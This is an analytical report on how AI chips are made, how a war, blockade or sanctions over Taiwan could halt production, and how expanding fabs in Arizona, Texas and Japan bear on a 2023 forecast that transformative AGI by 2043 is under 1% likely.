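# How expanding chip production changes the risk that a conflict halts AI progress

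## How AI chips are made and how a conflict could stop them

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, and their computing power, known as compute, is the main physical input to AI. Most of the world's AI chips pass through Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory, so forecasters have counted a war over Taiwan among the main ways that AI progress could stop. Chip companies are now adding factories quickly, including some in the United States and Japan. The risk depends on how many of the new factories are in Taiwan and how well the others could operate without it.

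### From a design to a server

A chip starts as a design, and the leading designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all of them American. Broadcom helps Google with its TPU, and firms such as Marvell and Alchip help Amazon with its Trainium, according to the *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. All four companies send their AI chip designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, rather than manufacturing the chips themselves. *Silicon Island*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces this division of labour to the 1990s, when American designers struggled to find factory capacity at home. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) supplied that capacity by working only as a contract manufacturer.

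A chip factory is called a fab. Its machines build up layers of circuitry on a wafer, a disc of silicon twelve inches across, which is later cut into dozens of AI processor dies. Isaacs (2025) testified to the US Senate Finance Committee that turning silicon into a packaged chip takes 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Each generation of the manufacturing process is called a node and is named by a nominal size. The leading AI chips of 2024 and 2025 used nodes of 3 to 5 nanometres. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, nearly all of it in Taiwan.

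AI chips share those wafers with phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four American designers took only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. In a shortage, they could therefore get more by outbidding other buyers. They could gain little this way at the next two steps, because almost nobody but AI chip designers uses them.

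The first is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Early estimates in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* put SK Hynix's share of the HBM supply for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of chips, at 60–70%. HBM made up about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025.

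The next step is advanced packaging. TSMC's process, CoWoS, places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows denser and shorter connections than ordinary packaging. In late 2025, every CoWoS plant was in Taiwan, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. So when TSMC made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona that October, the dies had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*.

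A finished wafer spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight more in packaging, assembly and final tests. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, build the packaged chips into servers. The servers go to data centres, a disproportionate number of which are in the United States.

### Why a lost fab is slow to replace

A fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, according to the standard figures that C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, gave on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That total of three to five years assumes that the manufacturing process already exists. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the total is more than five years if it includes developing the technology. He has a commercial interest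 in giving long estimates (he gave the first figures in April, in answer to a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips himself), but TSMC's record in Arizona supports them.

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021, finished construction around the middle of 2022 and started moving in tools that December, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*. Too few local workers knew how to install equipment in a chip plant, so TSMC sent hundreds of people from Taiwan and delayed the start of full production from 2024 to 2025. Some of the delay was specific to the site, but a typical American fab still takes about 38 months to build, compared with 19 in Taiwan, according to an engineering firm's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. American construction is slower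 because permits take longer and crews do not work around the clock.

Once the tools run, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A flaw at any of many hundreds of steps can ruin a chip, and finding the causes takes months of trial production. By October 2024, early yields at TSMC's Arizona plant had overtaken those of its plants in Taiwan, according to *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (Fortune, 2024). This is good evidence that TSMC can copy a process it has already mastered, but much weaker evidence that another company could do so with TSMC's plants in Taiwan out of action.

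The customer also has to make its design fit the fab's process rules and test sample chips from the new line before ordering in volume. Moving a design to another process "is not a small job", the Qualcomm engineer Lu Dai said in SEMI's *Qualcomm's Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips give a rough idea of the wait even when the foundry stays the same. TSMC's Arizona fab opened in late 2024, and volume production of Blackwell began there in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia begins volume production of Blackwell chips in TSMC's Arizona fab* (2025). Some of that gap may reflect Nvidia's own product schedule. Getting an AI chip into volume production there took four and a half years from the start of construction, and the chip still needed packaging in Taiwan.

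Converting an existing fab to make different chips adds capacity faster than building a new one. TSMC, for example, is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work in Taiwan. After a conflict, the first additional capacity would probably come from fabs that were still running and could switch to AI chips, and new fabs would come years later.

### How each kind of conflict stops output

"A war over Taiwan" covers several quite different events, and they would leave the fabs in different states.

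| Event | What happens | How chip output stops | The fabs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | China's coast guard inspects ships and sets terms for entry | Fuel or materials arrive late or not at all | Intact |
| Blockade | China's military cuts sea and air traffic | Power fails, materials run out, chips cannot leave | Mostly intact, but idle |
| Missile strikes | China hits targets in Taiwan and perhaps beyond | Damage to fabs, ports or the power grid | From idle to destroyed |
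| Invasion | Chinese troops fight for control of the island | Damage, sabotage, staff leaving, loss of foreign support | Damaged, or standing but unsupported |
| Sanctions | Governments ban trade with China or with fabs it has seized | Suppliers and customers withdraw | Intact |

CSIS defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement and a blockade as one led by the military. Legally, only a blockade is an act of war. In the milder of CSIS's two quarantine scenarios, China demands customs declarations from ships bound for Taiwan, concentrates on one main port, and starts to scale back after about a week if most companies comply. Chip production could survive that with little harm. But China could also hold up selected goods, most obviously fuel.

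Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy. Nearly half of its electricity comes from liquefied natural gas and another 30% from coal, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank. Taiwan has reserves of about 11 days of gas and 42 days of coal, according to ChinaTalk's *Taiwan's War on Renewables*. Fox News reported that FDD's analysts think an "energy quarantine" could halve power generation within weeks and force the government to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers.

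CSIS has done the most detailed work on a full blockade. It ran 26 war games, most simulating up to 20 weeks, and tracked how many ships reached Taiwan and how much electricity the island could then produce. It also calculated a baseline in which nothing gets through. In that case, coal runs out in week nine and electricity falls to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services, Mark Cancian said at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). All manufacturing, including chipmaking, then stops, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

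Taiwan's government seems unlikely to keep the fabs running as usual for long under a siege, despite their value, because they use so much electricity. TSMC used about 8% of the island's electricity in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). If supply fell to 20% of normal, running TSMC's fabs as usual would take 40% of the remaining electricity.

The baseline is a worst case, however. In one game the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys from Japan, and electricity fell to 35% before recovering fully by week 20, though more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. Chipmaking depends on fuel physically arriving and is hardly affected by its price. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC spends around 3% of its revenue on power and that electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs.

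Besides power, a blockade would cut off supplies of specialty chemicals and gases. TSMC keeps safety stocks of these but has not said how large they are. *Blockade*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a full blockade as halting air traffic as well as shipping. Finished chips could then not leave Taiwan, and wafers from Arizona could not come in for packaging.

Missile strikes would make repairs slower. If China bombarded Taiwan's grid, as Russia has bombarded Ukraine's, Taiwan would struggle to keep electricity flowing even if ships were still arriving, and unlike Ukraine it could not bring in supplies by land. A fab destroyed by a direct hit would take three to five years to rebuild. Strikes might also extend beyond Taiwan. In the most violent CSIS games, China attacked American bases in Japan, where TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production in 2028.

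China might not be able to run TSMC's fabs even if it captured them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in the summer of 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", according to eeNews Europe's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC 'not operable', says chairman*. He said a seized fab would be "not operable" because it depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis. Liu had a strong reason to discourage an attack, and nobody has tested his claim, but his reasoning is plausible. Even in peacetime, with every supplier willing to help, TSMC had trouble equipping a fab in Arizona until experienced people came from Taiwan. An occupying army would have to do without the foreign suppliers and probably without many of the engineers, some of whom would flee or refuse to work.

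An invader might also find the machines wrecked. The same article describes the "broken nest" strategy, a proposal by US military academics to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invades, so that the island would no longer be worth taking. In June 2022 a senior Chinese government economist urged China to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, according to TechSpot's *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"*. If Liu was right, a seizure would gain China very little. If it did work, the chips would go to Chinese companies, and American labs would lose as much as if the fabs had burned, though the world as a whole would lose less.

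Sanctions could stop production with hardly any fighting. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that even if an invasion sparked no wider war, the retaliation would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. The fabs would be undamaged, but governments would cut off the parts and software they need, which is the dependence Liu described. Governments can lift sanctions, so production might return sooner than after bombing if the staff and tools are still there.

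### What stops and what keeps running

All of these events affect the flow of compute, meaning the new chips added each year. They don't affect the stock of chips already installed unless the fighting reaches the data centres. A GPU in Texas needs electricity and cooling but nothing more from TSMC until it fails, so researchers could go on training and running models with the chips they had.

The faster chip production grows, the less the existing stock of chips makes up for a halt. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. If, as a simplification, output doubles every year, each year's new chips roughly equal all the chips made before them, so a year without production leaves the stock at about half the size it would otherwise have reached.

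Some AI chips would still reach buyers at the start of a conflict, because Nvidia could sell the finished products it had in stock. In January 2026 it held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, of which $8.8 billion was finished products. Another $8.8 billion was partly finished, and any of that waiting in Taiwan for packaging would be stuck.

Judging how much new factories abroad would help in a conflict requires two separate measures: the outside share, which is the fraction of production located outside Taiwan, and the surviving share, which is the fraction that would continue during the conflict. Suppose the world makes 100 AI chips a week, and fabs outside Taiwan produce the dies for 40 of them, but packaging plants outside Taiwan can finish only 15. The outside share of wafer production is 40%, but if Taiwan stops producing, the surviving share is only 15%. It would be even lower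 if those packaging plants needed a part made in Taiwan.

In late 2025, a fab in Arizona was making Blackwell wafers, but they had to be finished in Taiwan because there were no CoWoS packaging plants elsewhere. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona that will probably open in 2027 or 2028, and TSMC plans packaging plants of its own there. Fabs abroad also depend on Taiwan for new process nodes. TSMC ramps up its newest node in Taiwan first because production at that stage has to be close to research and development. A fab abroad could therefore keep making current chips during a conflict but have no newer node to move to.

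## The forecasting argument: does a world with many more chips still depend on Taiwan?

A war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's AI chip production. In a 2023 entry to an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30% chance that war would delay AGI past that date, mostly because of Taiwan. One critic replied that a world making enough chips for AGI would depend on Taiwan much less. The critic has a point, but it removes less of the risk than it seems to, because production can grow within Taiwan and a war can start before new factories elsewhere open.

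### Ten probabilities multiplied

The contest defined AGI as AI that people could train quickly and cheaply to do nearly all economically valuable tasks for about what a human costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require systems already at work on a large scale. They called it transformative AGI to distinguish it from AI that is highly capable but too expensive to replace many workers. They listed ten events that would all have to happen, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. They repeated the estimate for 2100 to check that the method could also produce a high probability.

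| What has to happen | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production scales massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
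| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of these | 0.4% | 41% |

For 2043, the first five factors, which cover technical and industrial obstacles, multiply to about 1.1%. The last five, which cover possible disruptions, multiply to 38%, so they lower the total far less.

The war factor rises to 90% for 2100 because the world would have decades to recover. A war counts as derailing AGI only if it makes AGI miss the forecast date, so a war that delayed AGI from 2041 to 2046 would count for the 2043 forecast but not for the 2100 one. Sanders later guessed, "without much thought", that the chance of AGI by 2053 was about 3%. He wrote that ten extra years would help a lot, partly because they would allow time to build fabs and recover from rare setbacks.

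### How much production the 46% requires

The phrase "massively scale" suggests a world full of new fabs. Most of the 46% comes from worlds that would not need them.

Nobody knew how much computing power transformative AGI would need, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave equal weight to seven possible requirements, from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion. They assumed chips that would last five years and be a hundred times as efficient as the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. For each requirement, they guessed the odds that the world could make the wafers and build the power plants in time.

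| Wafers needed | Wafers per year | Odds of success | Contribution to the 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 20,000 | 98% | 14 points |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 98% | 14 points |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 86% | 12 points |
| 10 million | 2 million | 34% | 5 points |
| 100 million | 20 million | 3% | 0.4 points |
| 1 billion or more | 200 million or more | Under 1% | Almost nothing |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the world made about 2 million leading-edge wafers in 2022, which they define as 5 nanometres, and that Nvidia's AI chips took roughly 20,000 wafers a year. About 40 of the 46 points therefore come from worlds where AI needs at most a tenth of 2022's leading-edge output. AI companies could get that much by outbidding other chip buyers, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that reallocation could in theory raise Nvidia's production a hundredfold. Even the 10-million-wafer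 case would take about as many wafers each year as the world made in 2022. Only the cases above 10 million wafers require an industry many times larger than 2022's, and they add less than half a point.

Something like the case in the third row had already happened by 2025, when the four big American designers were taking about 11% of leading-edge wafers, mostly from Taiwan. AI chip production had grown enormously, but its location had hardly changed.

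### Where the 30% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of derailment, and therefore a war factor of 70%.

The 40% estimate is based on other people's forecasts, all made between 2021 and 2023. Six superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 14% for a conflict between China and Taiwan killing at least 100 people within five years. If the yearly risk stays constant, that becomes 26% over ten years and 36% over fifteen. In May 2023, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 40% for a Chinese invasion by 2035. The highest figure, 71% over fifteen years, came from polls of international relations experts, but it depends on treating the fraction of experts who expected a conflict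 in the next year as the probability of one. The superforecasters' five years ended in July 2026 without a war over Taiwan, which was the more likely outcome under their 14% forecast.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards the lower end, with roughly 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They raised the combined figure to 40% because they thought progress towards AGI would itself make war more likely. They called this a substantial adjustment, but its size depends on how far the two risks overlap. If the risks are independent, they already combine to 37%, so the adjustment adds only 3 points. If every global war would begin over Taiwan, they combine to 30%, and the adjustment adds 10.

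The 75% allows for wars that stay limited or start when AGI is nearly finished. It also covers much more than damage to fabs. War could destroy data centres and power plants, cut off parts that only one factory in the world makes, divert chips to armies, or kill researchers in San Francisco and London. In the same discussion, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders separately estimated a 10% chance of nuclear war between great powers and a 70% chance that such a war would cause too long a delay, for a combined chance of 7%. So up to 7 of the 30 points would remain even if no AI chip had ever come from Taiwan. Some of those nuclear wars might start over Taiwan, but the location of the fabs would then make little difference to the delay.

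### The two factors don't fit together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader objected to how they had combined the 46% and the 70%. The reader found a 30% chance of derailment by war reasonable if chip supply stayed concentrated in Taiwan. But the method required an estimate for a world where chip production was on track to scale up massively, and the reader thought Taiwan would probably matter far less in that world. Sanders called this a great criticism. He said their odds of a Taiwan derailment might be too high because they were too anchored to the existing distribution of production, but he did not offer a new figure.

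He was right to concede. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that each estimate had to assume the earlier steps had happened, and they listed ways in which a world on its way to AGI would differ from the present. It would build fabs and power plants much faster, and it would face higher risks of regulation, engineered pandemics and war. They accounted for AI's effect on the motives for war, which raises the risk that war halts AI progress, but missed that new fabs would lower this risk by making Taiwan less important.

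It is much less clear how large the missing adjustment should be. The objection assumes that Taiwan's share will fall as chip production expands, but most of the 46% doesn't require that fall. TSMC could also build most of its new fabs in Taiwan.

Growth in chip production helps a little even if Taiwan keeps its share. Suppose the world makes 100 AI chips a week, 90 of them in Taiwan. If output grows tenfold and the share stays the same, fabs elsewhere make 100 a week, as many as the whole world did before. That would protect AI developers if they still needed only the old quantity. But if they expanded because AGI needs 1,000 a week, a war that left them with 100 would make the remaining work take ten times as long. The example also assumes that the surviving fabs can get packaging and memory without Taiwan.

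### A war during the build-up

Even if production has scaled up by the late 2030s, as forecast, the chip supply may still depend on Taiwan in 2028. If the risk of war is the same every year, as in the extrapolation from the superforecasters' 14%, about 72% of the fifteen-year risk falls in the first ten years. Factories that ended the dependence on Taiwan from year eleven onwards would come too late to protect against most of that risk. This may overstate the problem somewhat, since dispersing production would give some protection before then, and a war in the first few years would leave more time to catch up before 2043.

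The words "given that production has scaled" can also mislead. Taken literally, they include only worlds where no early war stopped the build-up, which makes the remaining danger look tiny. The same reader noticed a version of this problem. If the first five steps have only about a 1% chance of being finished before 2043, then in the worlds where they are finished, the last of them is probably finished just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war. On that reading, a 62% chance of derailment from all causes is far too high.

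Sanders answered that the estimate was instead the chance that a disaster stops a world that would otherwise have reached transformative AGI. Under that definition, a war in 2028 counts as derailing a chip build-up that would have finished in 2038. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had partly anticipated the difficulty, because a footnote in the paper gives chip production and derailments as a case where the opposite order might make more sense.

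The risk of war can be included in either the production estimate or a separate war factor, as long as it is counted only once. Suppose production would scale in 46% of worlds if there were no war, and war would stop 30% of those build-ups. One can multiply 46% by 70% to get 32%, or say that production actually scales in 32% of worlds and that no war can derail it afterwards. Considering only the worlds where production scaled therefore moves the risk from one factor to the other without reducing it. The paper bases its 46% on growth rates and construction times, with no visible deduction for war, so the war factor still has to include that risk. Dispersing production does reduce the risk, because a given war would then do less damage.

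AI progress could itself make war more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine a Russian or Chinese government watching an American company approach AGI, with little time to react and its country's exports, military power and place in the world possibly at stake. This is speculation about motives, and they estimate that it adds 3 to 10 percentage points to the chance of war. But it weakens the case that a world with more chips is safer. A government that wanted to stop American AI could attack data centres, power plants or the labs themselves, and new fabs outside Taiwan would protect none of these.

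### Samsung, Intel and spare capacity

Another forum reader questioned whether TSMC was so hard to replace, since Samsung seemed only about one generation behind and Intel perhaps two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make some of its graphics chips.

Sanders replied that losing TSMC would delay transformative AGI by a handful of years but not prevent it. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would have to get out of existing contracts. Moving the designs to Samsung's process would take more time. Every other TSMC customer would also be looking for a new supplier. He doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple, which was making about $10 billion of profit a month.

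That last point is out of date, because AI companies are now the buyers that others have to outbid. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $4 billion a quarter when it was made, whereas in 2025 the four big American designers spent $52 billion on chip components alone.

Sanders had a better argument that a world with far more fabs could still depend on Taiwan. He suggested that by 2035 Nvidia might be worth $10 trillion and already be filling Samsung's fabs as well as TSMC's. If TSMC then stopped producing, Nvidia could not move that production to Samsung, whose fabs would already be full. A bigger industry therefore need not have more spare capacity, and companies rushing to build AI will probably not leave expensive fabs idle in case of war.

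However, the lack of spare capacity elsewhere is a weaker answer to the original objection than it looks. Suppose Taiwan makes 60 of every 100 chips and all the other fabs are full. Nobody can replace the 60 quickly, but the other 40 will still be available if their makers can package them. Replacing lost output requires spare capacity, but spreading production across more places reduces how much is lost in the first place, and a full fab in Texas or Korea helps with that just as much as an idle one.

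In the same exchange, Sanders suggested that a delay of a few years might have a 50–50 chance of pushing AGI past 2043. The paper's 75% also covers nuclear wars, which would do more lasting damage, so the two figures do not contradict each other. But if 50% applied to every severe war, the chance of derailment would fall from 30% to 20%, even if no new fabs were built.

### How much the answer changes

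The war factor has little effect on the headline figure of 0.4%, because the other nine factors already make it so low. It would change the estimate a lot for someone who thinks AGI is likely. The last column below shows this for a hypothetical reader who gives the other nine factors a combined chance of 60%.

| Assumption about war | War factor | Total in the 2023 paper | Total for the optimist |
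|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.70 | 0.40% | 42% |
| Taiwan stops mattering after ten years | 0.77 | 0.44% | 46% |
| The paper's value for 2100 | 0.90 | 0.51% | 54% |
| Taiwan never matters, but nuclear war does | 0.93 | 0.53% | 56% |
| No war can derail progress | 1.00 | 0.57% | 60% |

The second and fourth rows treat everything except the 7 points for nuclear war as Taiwan risk. This favors the objection, because other wars could also do damage. The second row also uses the constant yearly risk over fifteen years.

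Removing the risk of war altogether raises both totals by the same proportion, 43%. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, this is a gain of less than a fifth of a percentage point, which would not have changed their conclusion or anyone's plans. For the optimist, it is a gain of 18 points, and war may well be the largest single obstacle left. The dispute over Taiwan therefore mattered little in the debate about the 2023 paper, but it becomes central for people who reject the paper's low estimates of technical progress.

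Timing also matters, as the second and fourth rows show. The optimist would gain 4 points if new fabs took ten years to make Taiwan irrelevant, and 14 if Taiwan were irrelevant from the start.

### Is multiplying many stages a mistake?

Some readers distrusted the whole method. Yudkowsky had warned years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that almost anything can look improbable if it is split into enough stages. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

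Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes. People estimate each stage's probability from their present view of the world, instead of imagining how they would see it if all the earlier stages had succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid very high probabilities for fear of sounding overconfident, so every extra stage lowers the overall estimate.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates for cryonics Yudkowsky had also attacked, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that two examples were too few to show that the method usually fails. He added that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many potential customers will get through each step to a purchase. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, said that its best forecasters broke questions down this way all the time.

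Kaufman's side seems right about the method in general. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic, so a critic has to show which input is wrong. The Taiwan objection does this by pointing to a clear case of the first mistake on Yudkowsky's list. The mistake is hard to avoid because someone picturing a world with ten times as many chips doesn't automatically reconsider where they are made.

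The reader who raised it also tried to measure the second mistake, the neglect of other routes. If extreme events can derail progress, others might "rerail" it by pushing a world that was going too slowly back onto a path to AGI by 2043. The reader named three: an international race like the one for nuclear weapons, an expensive early AGI that produces scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. With a 5% chance for each, at least one happens about 14% of the time. The calculation then has two parts:

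- Worlds not on track, but rerailed: 0.99 × 0.14 = 13.9%
- Worlds on track, and not derailed: 0.01 × 0.38 = 0.4%

Together they give about 14.2%, more than thirty times the original estimate. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly assigned such events a probability, and that assigning one was very reasonable.

The 14.2% is too high. The 5% figures for each event are only illustrations, and any one event would have to overcome every technical shortfall, from algorithms to robots, whereas a single war can stop progress. The reader admitted that rerailing progress is harder than derailing it if most worlds miss the deadline by decades, but noted that even 1% for each event would give a total of about 3%.

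The sum also assumes that the rerailed worlds avoid war, regulation and every other derailment. If those worlds instead have the same 38% chance of avoiding derailment, the total falls to about 6%. Raising the war factor from 0.70 to 0.90 then lifts the total to about 7%, a larger gain in percentage points than the entire original forecast. It is also odd to count an arms race only as speeding up AI, because the same rivalry could lead to a war that stops it.

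### A shorter wait with fewer new fabs

AI has advanced much faster since 2023 than a forecast of 0.4% would suggest. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, covers rapid growth in AI revenue, a jump in what models can do, and a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI. It also gives four reasons why AGI could still take a long time. None of this proves the 2023 forecast wrong, because it also required cheap robots and low running costs, and Sanders always thought AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI. But far more people now hold views like those of the optimist in the table.

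Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come in the last five years, and they told readers who expected it within five or ten years to reduce the odds of derailment substantially. At the superforecasters' constant rate, the risk of conflict is 14% over five years and 36% over fifteen. But a new fab can take about five years to build and bring up to full production. Someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s therefore faces fewer years of possible war, but can count only on fabs that are already running or under construction.

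## Where new fabs are being built and what share they will hold

In December 2026, TSMC had one fab in the United States making AI chips and planned to start volume production at a second in late 2027. Chip companies are building or planning several more in Arizona, Texas and Japan. But TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, so the share of advanced chips made elsewhere will rise slowly. Most forecasters expect the United States to have between 15% and 28% of advanced production by about 2030. American officials have set political targets of 40% or more, but most of the fabs needed to meet them could not open in time.

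### How fast output is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers, it grew roughly six times a year. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence is statistically weak, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's reported sales by July.

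Compute grows faster than the number of chips because each generation is more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. The industry can therefore keep increasing compute 2.5 times a year without also building 2.5 times as many fabs every year.

Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers accounted for about 12% of advanced processor output in 2025. If their wafer use doubled every year and total output stayed the same, their share would reach 96% by 2028. At that rate, outbidding phone makers for existing capacity could sustain their growth for a few years at most, after which they would need new fabs.

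Rapid growth has not by itself moved chip production out of Taiwan. Nvidia's chips in Epoch AI's sales data add up to the equivalent of about 77,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and about 832,000 in the third quarter of 2024, an almost elevenfold increase in under two years. TSMC made all of those processors in Taiwan, because its first Arizona fab only reached volume production at the end of 2024. This is fairly strong evidence that a much larger industry won't necessarily be more dispersed.

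### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, up from $12 billion when it chose the site in 2020. It had raised the figure to $65 billion by early 2025, then added $100 billion that March and another $100 billion in July 2026. The latest addition is for four more facilities, bringing the total to 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

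When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, C.C. Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this brought the company's total investment in the state to $365 billion. Wei was referring to money he had already announced in July. TSMC said the same day that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House release the next day continued to use $365 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

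| Facility | Process | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 (4 nm class) | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 (3 nm) | Building complete since 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 (2 nm and its successor) | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm class or newer | Early site work | No date |
| Fifth fab | 2 nm class or newer | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |
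| Sixth fab | 2 nm class or newer | Planned | No date |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | Before 2029 |
| Second packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Planned | No date |
| Four more facilities | Fabs for 2 nm and below, and packaging | Announced in July | No date |

Only part of the first fab's output is AI chips. Apple expects the plant to make more than 100 million chips for its phones, tablets and watches in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and AMD has validated a server processor there. In a crisis, AI companies could try to outbid Apple and AMD for those wafers if the fab's process suited AI chips.

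AI chips are moving quickly from 4 to 3 nanometres in late 2025 and 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce, cited in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. The Arizona fab cannot make 3-nanometre chips in volume until the second half of 2027. Until then, the share of the newest AI chips made outside Taiwan could fall even if the fab runs at full capacity.

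The next node has a similar delay. TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan, in the last quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). If the third Arizona fab opens in 2029 or 2030, it will be about four years behind Taiwan. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, the node after that, in 2028. It expects to bring A14 to Arizona eventually but has given no date.

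TSMC will probably start packaging chips in Arizona after its second fab there starts production. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, said in April 2026 that the company aimed to have CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, in Arizona before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). TSMC could therefore make 3-nanometre dies in Arizona for a year before it can package them there. Amkor's plant might package them in the meantime if it opens in 2027, but if it is delayed to 2028, the dies would depend on packaging plants in Taiwan.

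### Other fabs outside Taiwan

Samsung is the only company besides TSMC with a large contract to make AI processors at a new American fab. It had planned to open its plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, but delayed it because it lacked customers. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip there, and aimed to begin production in 2026. Tesla wants the chip mainly for cars and robots. The contract gives Samsung a reason to finish the fab, but it is little evidence of whether Nvidia or Google could use the fab.

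Intel began volume production on its newest process, 18A, at a fab in Chandler, Arizona, in 2025. The first products were its own laptop and server processors, not AI chips in the sense used here. Intel also postponed its planned fabs in Ohio from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. TrendForce considers both Samsung and Intel to be behind TSMC at 3 nanometres. In the near term, Intel may matter more for packaging. Its EMIB process joins dies with small silicon bridges. Customers who cannot get enough CoWoS have become interested in EMIB, partly because Intel can do the work in the United States.

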